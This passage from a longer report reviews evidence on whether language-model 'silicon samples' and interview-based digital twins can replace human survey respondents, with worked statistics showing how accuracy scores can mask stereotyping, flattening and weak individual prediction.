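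Newer tests still find that models leave out answers people give. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* found that, when respondents could choose several options, the model picked some options less than 1 per cent of the time although more than 5 per cent of people had chosen them. Verasight sells surveys of human respondents, so it benefits commercially if synthetic ones fail. Its first report, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), found that even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3 per cent of people did. For a new question about AI, "don't know" may be one of the most informative answers.

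Pew Research Center published a larger investigation in September 2026, using synthetic respondents that it calls digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. One would expect both patterns if a model gives most people with similar profiles the answer typical of their type.

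Other systems have made groups look too similar. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system called THESEUS, whose estimates for Democrats, Republicans and independents were all too close to an even split. Because systems err in opposite directions, it is hard to correct silicon samples with a general rule. Widening the differences between groups, as YouGov does with its constituency estimates, would help with THESEUS but worsen the errors that Pew found.

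### Small groups and national averages

Kennedy, Shor and Austin found that language models were substantially less accurate for people with less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. Researchers have hoped that the models would be most useful for groups like these, which surveys struggle to reach.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) describe two problems, misportrayal and flattening, that can arise when a language model answers as a member of a demographic group. They expect misportrayal because text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. They expect flattening because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's typical answer over the range of views within it. Wang and colleagues compared four language models with 3,200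 participants covering 16 demographic identities and found evidence of both problems. They also proposed prompting techniques that reduced the problems but did not remove them.

Models can also misrepresent how people see a group. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared how 193 people and five open models rated stereotypes of 50 identity groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than people did, and historically privileged groups more positively. These errors concern the groups being rated, so they do not show how well a model would predict the answers of those groups' members.

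Arif Khan and colleagues measured the errors with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the ratings in one distribution would have to move to match the other. If three people give ratings of 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives 3, 4 and 5, the distance is 1. The average distance between people and models was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, taken from differences between traits in the human ratings. They also compared fidelity between groups, using a Fidelity Parity Ratio. For all five models, the ratio was below four-fifths, the researchers' threshold for comparable treatment, when the groups differed by disability, race, nationality, language or socio-economic status.

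A national average can hide very large errors of this sort. The invented figures below show support for a rule that would stop an assistant from telling the parent anything.

| Group | Share of population | True support | Predicted support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| B | 49% | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| C | 2% | 50% | 20% | −30 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **50%** | **49.4%** | **−0.6** |

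The prediction for each group is wrong by at least 10 points, but the national figure is almost perfect. The errors for A and B cancel, as in the election forecasts. C makes up 2 per cent of the population, so only 2 per cent of its error carries into the national figure. A developer who saw only the bottom row would have no reason to suspect that the model had misclassified most of C's supporters as opponents.

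In real data, errors are also larger for subgroups than for the whole population. In Verasight's first report, national estimates on familiar political questions were within 4 points of the correct figures, but Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives an average error of 10 points for subgroups and up to 30 for the smallest. Among Black respondents, the error in estimated disapproval of President Trump was as large as 15 points, according to FlowingData. In the test of THESEUS, the average error was 6.6 points nationally, compared with 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

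Checking a small group's results requires people from that group. A representative survey of 1,500 people would include about 30 members of group C. Their average answer would have a standard error of about 9 points, so the survey could easily miss a 15-point error in the synthetic results. Generating more synthetic respondents does not help. When Verasight increased the number in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7, because errors that the respondents share do not average out.

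### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a human poll on approval of Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Using newer language models, combining models and adding live news did not improve the results, and some made them worse.

Familiar political questions are easier to predict for two reasons. Profiles normally include a person's party, which is a strong predictor of the answer. Pollsters have also asked these questions so often that a model's training text contains many of the results, so a model can score well by reproducing published figures. Neither helps with a question such as whether an assistant should tell a parent about a teenager's questions, because the parties have no well-known positions on it and there may be no earlier polls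 to learn from. A high score on presidential approval is therefore poor evidence that the same method would work for value specification.

The only way to rule out that a model is recalling results is to have it make predictions before those results exist. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested such predictions in 14 competitive American races. The researchers adjusted a table of 21 million population cells to match the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification, then drew 1,000 profiles from it for each state. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each simulated person would vote for each candidate, and Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before election day.

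| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (root-mean-square) error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight calculated these errors from preliminary returns. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is only about 4 points in each party's share, and the polls did badly too. Removing the average lean from both sets of forecasts would leave typical errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points. This is modest evidence that the polls were better, because there were only 14 races and a difference of one winner between the methods. It is stronger evidence that a leading model had not made polls unnecessary, because Verasight considers elections close to a best case for synthetic respondents.

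Differences between demographic groups of synthetic voters correlated at 0.79 with those in a large survey of voters. They generally went in the right direction but were too small. The largest errors concerned young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These people's profiles contain the least information about their vote, and most people's profiles similarly contain little information about how they would answer a new question about AI.

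### What the defenders reply

Anthis and colleagues (2025) accept that simulated people are too uniform, that models are biased and that accuracy may not carry over to new settings, but they think researchers can solve these problems with better prompts, training and testing. In July 2025, Anthis said that another year's work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford Report, 2025). Pew's report and Verasight's Senate test came out after that year had passed. However, Verasight made its Senate forecasts by prompting a general-purpose model, so it did not test the more specialised training that some researchers favour.

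Kolluri, Wu and colleagues tried such training in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025). They collected 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and trained open models to predict them. On studies excluded from training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36 per cent better than the original model's. This suggests that some of the missing disagreement comes from how developers train assistants, and that training on human answers can restore part of it.

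The defenders' strongest evidence comes from experiments. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants, in which researchers showed people different texts and compared their answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample's answers to each text, then predicted the effect by subtracting the average answer to one text from the average answer to another.

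Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. *AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the archive. The correlation remained high for studies not published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so GPT-4 cannot simply have remembered them. In a second archive of 15 "megastudies", large experiments that each compare many treatments, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

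These results are compatible with the poor performance of silicon samples in surveys. Suppose a briefing raises real support for a rule from 45 to 50 per cent, while support in the simulated sample rises from 60 to 70. The simulation overestimates support by 15 to 20 points, but it correctly predicts that the briefing increases support, because subtracting the first figure from the second removes most of the error. However, the predicted increase is twice the real one. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predictions in the Nature study were too large by about the same factor. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation with the real effects unchanged, so a correlation does not reveal this error.

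A developer could therefore use a model to choose between two explanations of a proposed rule, but would still need to ask people to find out how many support the rule. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. The study found that the model was broadly accurate across demographic groups, though somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Pew's synthetic respondents were especially inaccurate for Republicans, so a model that can predict what changes a group's opinions may still be wrong about what those opinions are.

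### Using predictions alongside human answers

Some researchers want to keep the human survey and use predictions to get more out of it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement for people, and examine several ways of combining the two in experiments. In its simplest form, the "prediction-powered" approach to estimating an average is:

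estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) for the people asked

Suppose a developer has profiles of 10,000 people, and a model predicts that 60 per cent of them would support a rule. The developer then asks 500 of these people, chosen at random. The model predicted that 59 per cent of the 500 would say yes, but only 48 per cent do. Because the model overestimated support in this sample by 11 percentage points, the developer subtracts 11 from the original 60 and estimates that 49 per cent of the 10,000 support the rule.

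The benefit depends on how well the predictions distinguish one person from another. If *r* is the correlation between predictions and answers across people, then in the simplest case, with well-calibrated predictions for a very large number of profiles, *n* interviews become as informative as *n* ÷ (1 − *r*²) interviews without predictions. The 500 interviews would be equivalent to about 667 with a correlation of 0.5, but only about 521 with a correlation of 0.2, which hardly justifies the effort. The method also does little for small groups. For example, a sample of 500 Americans would include very few Black Republicans, so a correction based on their answers would be mostly noise.

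A higher correlation requires a model that can distinguish Ana from other slightly conservative, churchgoing women in Arizona. Adding facts to the profile does not always help. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that extra information about respondents could make the predictions less accurate. Builders of more ambitious digital twins give the model a long interview with the person or hundreds of that person's answers.

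## Digital twins built from interviews and long questionnaires

A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one real person to predict that person's answers. If the data include the reasons Ana disagrees with other churchgoing women in Arizona, her twin might predict her answer about the worried parent, not just theirs.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI system interviewed each of them by voice for about two hours. The script had 99 questions, starting with the person's life story and moving on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. After each answer, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to continue with the script or ask a follow-up question. On average, an interview included 82 follow-ups, and the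 participant spoke about 6,500 words.

The participants then took the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of people's circumstances and opinions. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To predict an answer, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript, followed by the question and its possible answers. In the original version, GPT-4o first wrote notes on each transcript as a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each question, it received the notes of the expert best suited to the subject and considered why the participant might choose each option before making a prediction. When the transcript doesn't contain the answer, the model has to infer it.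 For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The study is still a working paper, listed as one on Stanford's project page under an earlier title, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. A revision from late 2026 replaces GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and adds many tests. Since the original study, three of the researchers have founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it.

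### What 85 per cent means

The original study became known for the finding that its GPT-4o agents reproduced people's GSS answers with 85 per cent accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not a raw rate of agreement, and gives about 70 per cent as the equivalent figure for agents that had only demographic details. Both figures are normalised accuracies:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the agent matches ÷ share the person repeats two weeks later

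Suppose Ana answers 100 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her agent matches 68 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 68 ÷ 80, or 85 per cent, even though it got 32 of the 100 answers wrong.

The table shows Park and colleagues' revised results for 150 GSS questions. The right-hand column divides each average by the participants' own consistency, 79.5 per cent. This makes sense because we can't expect a model to predict an answer that Ana herself would change. But the result doesn't show how well a model could do without knowing anything about her.

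| Method | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

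Predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75 per cent. Demographic details added about one percentage point to the raw score, while the interview added ten.

People's consistency also only approximates the retest ceiling, which is the best score any predictor could reach given that people do not always repeat their answers. Suppose Ben says yes to a question nine times out of ten, at random. His answers on two occasions will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time, giving it a normalised accuracy of 110 per cent (0.90 / 0.82). Some of the GPT-4o results exceeded 100 per cent. For example, the agents matched 97 per cent of participants' answers about marital status, slightly more than the participants themselves repeated on the retest.

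People are likely to mention their marital status in an interview about their lives. The same agents matched 53 per cent of answers on same-sex marriage and 33 per cent on whether the country spends too much on space exploration (69 and 45 per cent after normalisation). An average over the whole GSS therefore probably overstates how well the agents would predict answers to questions about values, which are the questions a developer would want to ask.

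### Twin-2K-500

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, which are hard to anonymise. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public dataset, described in *Twin-2K-500*, that other researchers can use to build and test twins. They surveyed Americans in four waves in early 2025. The 2,058 people who completed all four spent an average of 2.4 hours and earned $37 each. The version published in Marketing Science, *Database Report*, lists the 500 questions in the first three waves. Of these, 14 cover demographics, 279 cover personality, 85 test knowledge and reasoning, and 34 measure economic preferences. Another 48 come from classic experiments on biases in judgement, and 40 ask whether the person would buy a product at a given price.

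The fourth wave repeated the 88 questions on biases and products to measure how consistently people answered them. Toubia and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each person's other answers and had it predict these 88. It was 71.7 per cent accurate, compared with 81.7 per cent for the participants' repeated answers, so its normalised accuracy (the first figure divided by the second) was about 88 per cent.

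That figure is not comparable with Park and colleagues' 85 per cent, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on questions with a numerical scale. Predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, for example, scored 83 per cent. Random guessing scored 59.2 per cent on their test, or 72 per cent after normalisation.

Some of the errors were large and went in one direction. One question offered a vaccine with a 5 per cent risk of death that prevented a flu with a 10 per cent risk. About 45 per cent of participants refused it, while the model predicted that 4 per cent would. About 45 per cent also supported increasing deportations, but the model predicted that 74 per cent would oppose this, leaving at most 26 per cent in favour. In both cases, the model had each person's party and ideology.

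### Nineteen new studies

A larger team that included Toubia invited the same participants back for 19 new studies between April and June 2025, and 1,784 of them took part. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in Science Advances in 2026) compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes, ranging from views on privacy to willingness to share a particular news article. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording the outcomes and the main measures of performance in advance.

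Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given one person's answers to all 500 earlier questions. For comparison, the team ran GPT-4.1 with either only the 14 demographic answers or no personal data.

| Information about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic answers | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

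Accuracy again gives partial credit for near misses. For each outcome, the correlation measures how well the predictions distinguish people who gave higher answers from those who gave lower ones. Adding 486 answers to the demographic details raised the correlation but did not significantly change accuracy.

Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example. Two people of similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. From demographics alone, the model might predict 3 for both. From their full records, it might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

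The twins were no better at estimating averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers compare to the error from surveying about ten people. Changing the language model did not help much. The team tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the dataset, but the highest correlation, 0.232, came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero.

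Part of the problem may be that the 500 questions, which include personality and reasoning tests, reveal little about whether someone will, for example, share a particular article. Peng and colleagues also trained XGBoost, a conventional statistical model, separately for each outcome, using some participants' answers to predict the others'. Even with 650 people's answers to the question it was predicting, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This comparison also provides the best argument for the twins, because XGBoost needed about 180 people's answers to match the correlation the twins achieved without any.

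### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the GPT-4.1 twins misrepresented people. One was "insufficient individuation", meaning that the twins stayed too close to what the model would predict for anybody. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by an average of 0.175 from the model's answers without personal data, but by 0.252 from the real people's answers. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

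When the twins departed from the generic answer, they tended to stereotype. The twins' answers were closest to those of the model given only demographic details, differing by 0.132. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of as the particular woman whose data it has.

The twins showed representation bias, meaning they were more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people who had more education or higher incomes, held moderate political views, or attended religious services moderately often.

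The researchers also found ideological biases, including one in favour of technology. The twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the participants were, and saw targeted advertising as less of an invasion of privacy. If the same bias affects questions about AI, a developer who consulted twins would overestimate how comfortable people are with what an assistant does.

The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins did almost perfectly on factual questions that many participants got wrong, and they missed some common human biases. In a new experiment, participants tended to keep whichever option the researchers had preselected, but the twins did not. The twins did show this tendency strongly in a famous older experiment on it, probably because the model had learned the published result.

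### Why both results can be correct

A normalised accuracy of 85 per cent is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 because they measure different things. A twin gains accuracy whenever it matches a person's answer, even one that nearly everybody gives. The correlation for a single question rises only if the twins correctly predict which people will answer higher or lower than others.

Park and colleagues reported correlations much higher than 0.20, but they calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. People generally rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model can get a high correlation across personality traits by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. In the revised study, Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographic details, reached a correlation of 0.73 this way. Its average error was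 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample's average for everyone.

The original GPT-4o agents' correlation on the economic games depended heavily on how it was calculated. It was about 0.3 when calculated across the five games for each person, but between 0.03 and 0.12 across people for each game, even lower than the average that Peng and colleagues found.

The two teams also asked about different things. The GPT-4o agents' correlations across people ranged from 0.35 to 0.68 for the five personality traits. A life story probably reveals more about how outgoing or anxious someone is than 500 survey answers reveal about their response to an unfamiliar experiment. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes, and on outcomes where some answers are more socially acceptable than others. The question about the worried parent may well have both features.

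### Ordinary surveys instead of interviews

The revised study suggests that a twin does not need an interview. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 69.3 per cent of GSS answers when it had only the person's other answers to the GSS and the personality questionnaire, about the same as with the interview. The interviews were more useful for questions about background, work and religion, and the surveys for questions about attitudes. With four-fifths of each interview removed, the model still matched 67.1 per cent.

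Researchers who design psychological tests also check whether answers to different questions are related as they should be. Park and colleagues did this for the GSS by measuring the average strength of the correlation between pairs of questions. It was 0.12 for the participants, 0.36 for Claude Opus 5.5 given demographic details, and 0.21 when the model was given both the interview and the survey. The simulated attitudes were also too closely tied to political ideology, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 among the participants. A set of twins would therefore look more like two opposing camps than the public does. This could distort a process such as Anthropic's public constitution experiment, which relied on groups formed from participants' votes.

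Several of the distortions that Peng and colleagues found were smaller in this study. With both sources of data, the model's predictions agreed more often with the real person's answers (73 per cent) than with the answers it gave when it wasn't simulating anyone in particular (64 per cent). Accuracy varied by income and education no more than people's consistency in repeating their own answers did. Hyper-rationality did not decrease, and no version of the model predicted choices in the economic games better than the sample's average did. The two studies used different people, questions and language models, so comparing them does not show which difference accounts for the better results.

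The most accurate predictions came from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions. It matched 75.2 per cent of GSS answers. But this training would not help with an entirely new question, because it requires answers that many people have already given.

When a poll has already asked a question, it may also be a better guide to public opinion than digital twins. On 132 questions, the public results of the 2022 GSS were closer to the participants' overall distribution of answers than any of the Claude Opus 5.5 twins. About 7 per cent of the GSS answers would have had to change to match that distribution, compared with 11 per cent for the best twins. But the best twins predicted individuals more accurately, matching 71.8 per cent of participants' answers, compared with 56.3 per cent for the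 most common GSS answer to each question.

Twins are much cheaper to question than people once the data exist. At list prices, Claude Opus 5.5 could produce 244 answers from one participant's interview and survey for $1.91, while Park and colleagues paid each person $30 to take part in the second wave. They had also paid each person $60 for the interview and first set of surveys, which they consider worthwhile only if the material bears on many later questions. In their example, an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predicting answers about exercise. By the same reasoning, a developer who wanted to predict what Ana thinks an assistant should tell a parent would probably have to interview her about privacy, parenting and trust in technology.

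## How much of a digital twin's accuracy concerns the individual

If a developer did interview Ana about privacy and parenting, her twin's accuracy score would not show whether the interview had helped, because the twin could score well by giving the answers that most people give. Ahn and colleagues separated these two sources of accuracy by splitting each answer into parts, and they applied the method to predictions that four earlier research teams had released.

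### The parts of an answer

The method starts by subtracting the item mean from a person's answer, which leaves the person's deviation:

answer = item mean + deviation

Some of the deviation would appear again if the person answered the same question a few weeks later. The rest is noise, such as a passing mood or a misread word:

deviation = stable signal + noise

The stable signal itself has two parts. Some people give higher ratings than others to almost everything, and Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal. The person-by-item signal is a person's stable deviation on a particular question after accounting for this tendency. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do but like cilantro less, and a general tendency to like things wouldn't explain both.

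stable signal = person signal + person-by-item signal

The table splits Ana's three answers about the worried parent in this way. The figures are again invented.

| | Self-harm | Contraception | Homework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Person signal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Person-by-item signal | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Noise | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Ana's answer** | **10** | **2** | **3** |

Ana generally favours telling the parent a little less than other people do. A twin that had learned only this would predict 7, 4 and 3. It would put her below average on self-harm, but she is above average there because she makes an exception for danger. A twin that captured her whole stable signal would predict 9, 3 and 2. It would still miss each answer by a point, which no twin could avoid.

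Researchers can measure the noise by asking people the same questions twice. Write the two deviations as *d*₁ = *s* + *e*₁ and *d*₂ = *s* + *e*₂, where *s* is the stable signal and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the noise on each occasion. If the noise is equally large both times and unrelated to anything else, the two deviations have only *s* in common, so:

correlation(*d*₁, *d*₂) = Var(*s*) ÷ [Var(*s*) + Var(*e*)]

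Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The retest correlation therefore equals the stable share of the variance in deviations. It is also the retest ceiling for any predictor, because the best possible twin would predict *s* exactly but could not predict *e*. This ceiling is stricter than the normalised accuracy that Park and colleagues used. A model that always predicted "yes" for Ben could score 110 per cent on normalised accuracy, but it would get no credit here because it would not distinguish Ben from anyone else.

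### Predicting the average for everyone

Ahn and colleagues compared the language model with an item-mean baseline on each dataset. The baseline predicts a person's answer to a question from the average of other participants' answers to it, so it uses no information about the person. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations across all people and questions.

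| Source of the predictions | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the item-mean baseline | Squared correlation with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies (GPT-4.1) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 (GPT-4.1-mini) | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Argyle and colleagues' election survey (GPT-3) | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Kolluri and colleagues' experiments (a model trained on other experiments) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

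The accuracy scores run from 0 to 100, but each dataset has its own scoring rule, so scores are comparable only within a row. The baseline scored higher than the twins in every row, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. This changes how to interpret the normalised accuracy of about 88 per cent that Toubia and colleagues reported for Twin-2K-500. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the baseline, which used no information about any individual, reached 92.6 per cent of the participants' own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0 per cent.

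The twins did contain some information about individuals, but very little. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions for Peng and colleagues' studies to other participants 10,000 times. The squared correlation never rose above 0.04 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when each prediction stayed with the right person.

The comparison puts the twins at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the baseline uses human answers to the question it is predicting and the language model had none. Jia and colleagues, who tested digital personas on a Dutch survey, left such baselines out for this reason. A developer with a new question about parents and teenagers would have no average answer to use, but a twin might still provide a rough estimate of it. Across the 133 questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed from Peng and colleagues' studies, the average predictions correlated at 0.77 with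 the average answers. The baseline shows only that a twin's accuracy score is no evidence that the twin captures anything specific to Ana.

Twins can beat the baseline of giving everybody the most common answer. In Park and colleagues' revised study, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8 per cent of participants' answers when it had both their interviews and their other survey answers, compared with 59.3 per cent for the baseline. That study used a newer model and much richer data than Ahn and colleagues did, and many of its questions concerned participants' circumstances, which they may have mentioned in their interviews. None of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed included long interviews, and they tested no model newer than Gemini 3 Pro, released by Google in late 2025. Their results are strong evidence about twins built from questionnaires with the models of that period, but weaker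 evidence about the best twins a developer could build now.

### What the twins missed

Noise in people's deviations limits how high the correlation can be. Only Twin-2K-500 could measure this limit, because its participants had answered 49 of the relevant questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. The retest correlation was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable. The twins explained 5.3 per cent of the variance, only about 9 per cent of what a perfect predictor could have explained.

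| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance | Amount the twin predicted | Amount the person's earlier answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The person-by-item signal was about 8.5 times as large as the person signal. These people therefore differed mostly in how they reacted to particular questions, and the twins predicted only a tenth of that variation. A person's own earlier answer to the same question predicted 58 per cent of it, falling short of 100 mainly because the earlier answer contained noise too. (Noise alone would lower the figure to about 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5), or 59 per cent, since 37.5 of the 38.8 points of noise affected single questions.) Looking up an old answer is therefore far better than asking a twin, but it only works for questions the person has already answered.

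"Noise" here means anything that changed between the two occasions. If Ana talked to her son in the meantime and sincerely changed her mind, the change counts as noise, although a developer might consider her second answer more important.

#### Policy questions

The average combines very different results for different types of question. Ten of the 49 questions asked whether participants supported particular policies. On these, the twins predicted person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 percentage points of the variance in deviations, out of 55.7 available, or about a quarter. Another ten questions asked participants to guess how much of the public supported the same policies, and on these the twins predicted 1.5 points out of 33.9. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they predicted 0.4 points out of 49.7, less than a hundredth.

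This is the most encouraging result for value specification, since a rule about what an assistant tells parents is closer to a policy than to a puzzle about probability. But the twins' data included each person's party and ideology, which would help predict opinions on policies that divide the parties much more than on policies that don't. Similarly, in the election survey, GPT-3's squared correlation was 21 per cent for ideology and 19 per cent for party, which are closely related, but 5 per cent for interest in politics and 0.05 per cent for patriotism.

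#### Information the model did not use

Twins might miss the person-by-item signal because their data do not contain it, or because the language model fails to extract it. Ahn and colleagues tested how much of the signal the data contained by fitting a ridge regression to the same records. This standard statistical model weights each piece of information and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting noise. The squared correlation between its predictions and the deviations was 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500 and 9.0 per cent in Peng and colleagues' studies, compared with 5.3 and 4.4 per cent for the twins.

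Unlike the twins, the ridge regression was trained on other participants' answers to each question, so it could learn, for example, that people who score high on anxiety tend to give higher answers. It was never given the answers of the person it was predicting. Its success shows that the records held more information about individuals than the language model extracted. But the regression cannot predict answers to a question that nobody has answered, and even with other people's answers to learn from, it left about three-quarters of the stable signal in Twin-2K-500 unexplained.

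More information about each person helped a little. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1's squared correlation rose from 0.1 per cent with no personal data to 2.2 per cent with demographic details and 4.4 per cent with the full record. Telling the model to reason step by step did not raise it further.

Participants in those studies answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that the answers were as stable as in Twin-2K-500, where the retest correlation was 0.612. On that assumption, the twins predicted 9 per cent of the person-by-item signal. If the correlation had been only 0.3, they would have predicted about 26 per cent and still missed most of the signal.

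### Why training on human answers did not help

Twins' answers vary too little, and a model might learn this pattern because always giving the most common answer matches more people. Suppose that 60 per cent of people like Ana say yes and 40 per cent say no. A model that says yes at random 60 per cent of the time will match a person's answer with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent. A model that always says yes will match 60 per cent of the time. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove the general case in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. If a share *p*ᵢ of people hold opinion *i* and the model gives that opinion with probability *q*ᵢ, its expected success rate is Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ. This can never exceed the largest *p*ᵢ, so a model with no further information about a person does best by always giving the most common opinion.

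The proof assumes that training rewards only correct guesses. A language model trained to continue text scores best when it assigns each answer its true probability, which preserves the 60–40 split unless the researcher records only the most likely answer.

Training a model further on people's actual answers, known as fine-tuning, can restore the variety. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions in their new studies rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the person-by-item signal it predicted fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of the variance, and the average error in its estimates of the item means rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

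A model can produce more varied answers without learning who holds the unusual opinions. Suppose it learns that 40 per cent of people like Ana say no, and gives that answer to an arbitrary 40 per cent of their twins. The spread will be right, but many of the twins that say no will belong to people who would say yes. If the added variation is unrelated to people's real deviations, the squared correlation falls in inverse proportion to the square of the spread. That would reduce the 4.3 points to 4.3 × (0.63 ÷ 0.93)², or about 2.0, close to the observed 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, where Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives a fall from 5.7 points to 3.7. The actual figure was 0.5, so fine-tuning there must also have removed much of what the model had been getting right.

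The simplest of Kolluri and colleagues' fine-tuned models had a squared correlation of 7.6 per cent on the 170 studies used to train it, but only 0.7 per cent on 40 new studies kept out of the training. A second version, trained to make real answers more likely than wrong ones, reached 1.8 per cent on the new studies, about the same as GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model with no such training. The training made the overall distribution of answers to new studies more realistic, as Kolluri and colleagues reported, but did not make the model any better at telling participants apart.

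### Adding predictions to a smaller survey

Weak predictions might still save a developer some interviews if their errors do not distort the result. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why even highly accurate predictions can distort it. Suppose a developer wants to know how far parents and non-parents disagree about the assistant, and the model's predictions are 5 points too high for parents and 5 points too low for non-parents. If the two groups are equally large, the overall average will be right, but the gap between them will be wrong by 10 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which predictions were 90 per cent accurate, but an analysis using them was off by roughly 30 per cent, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

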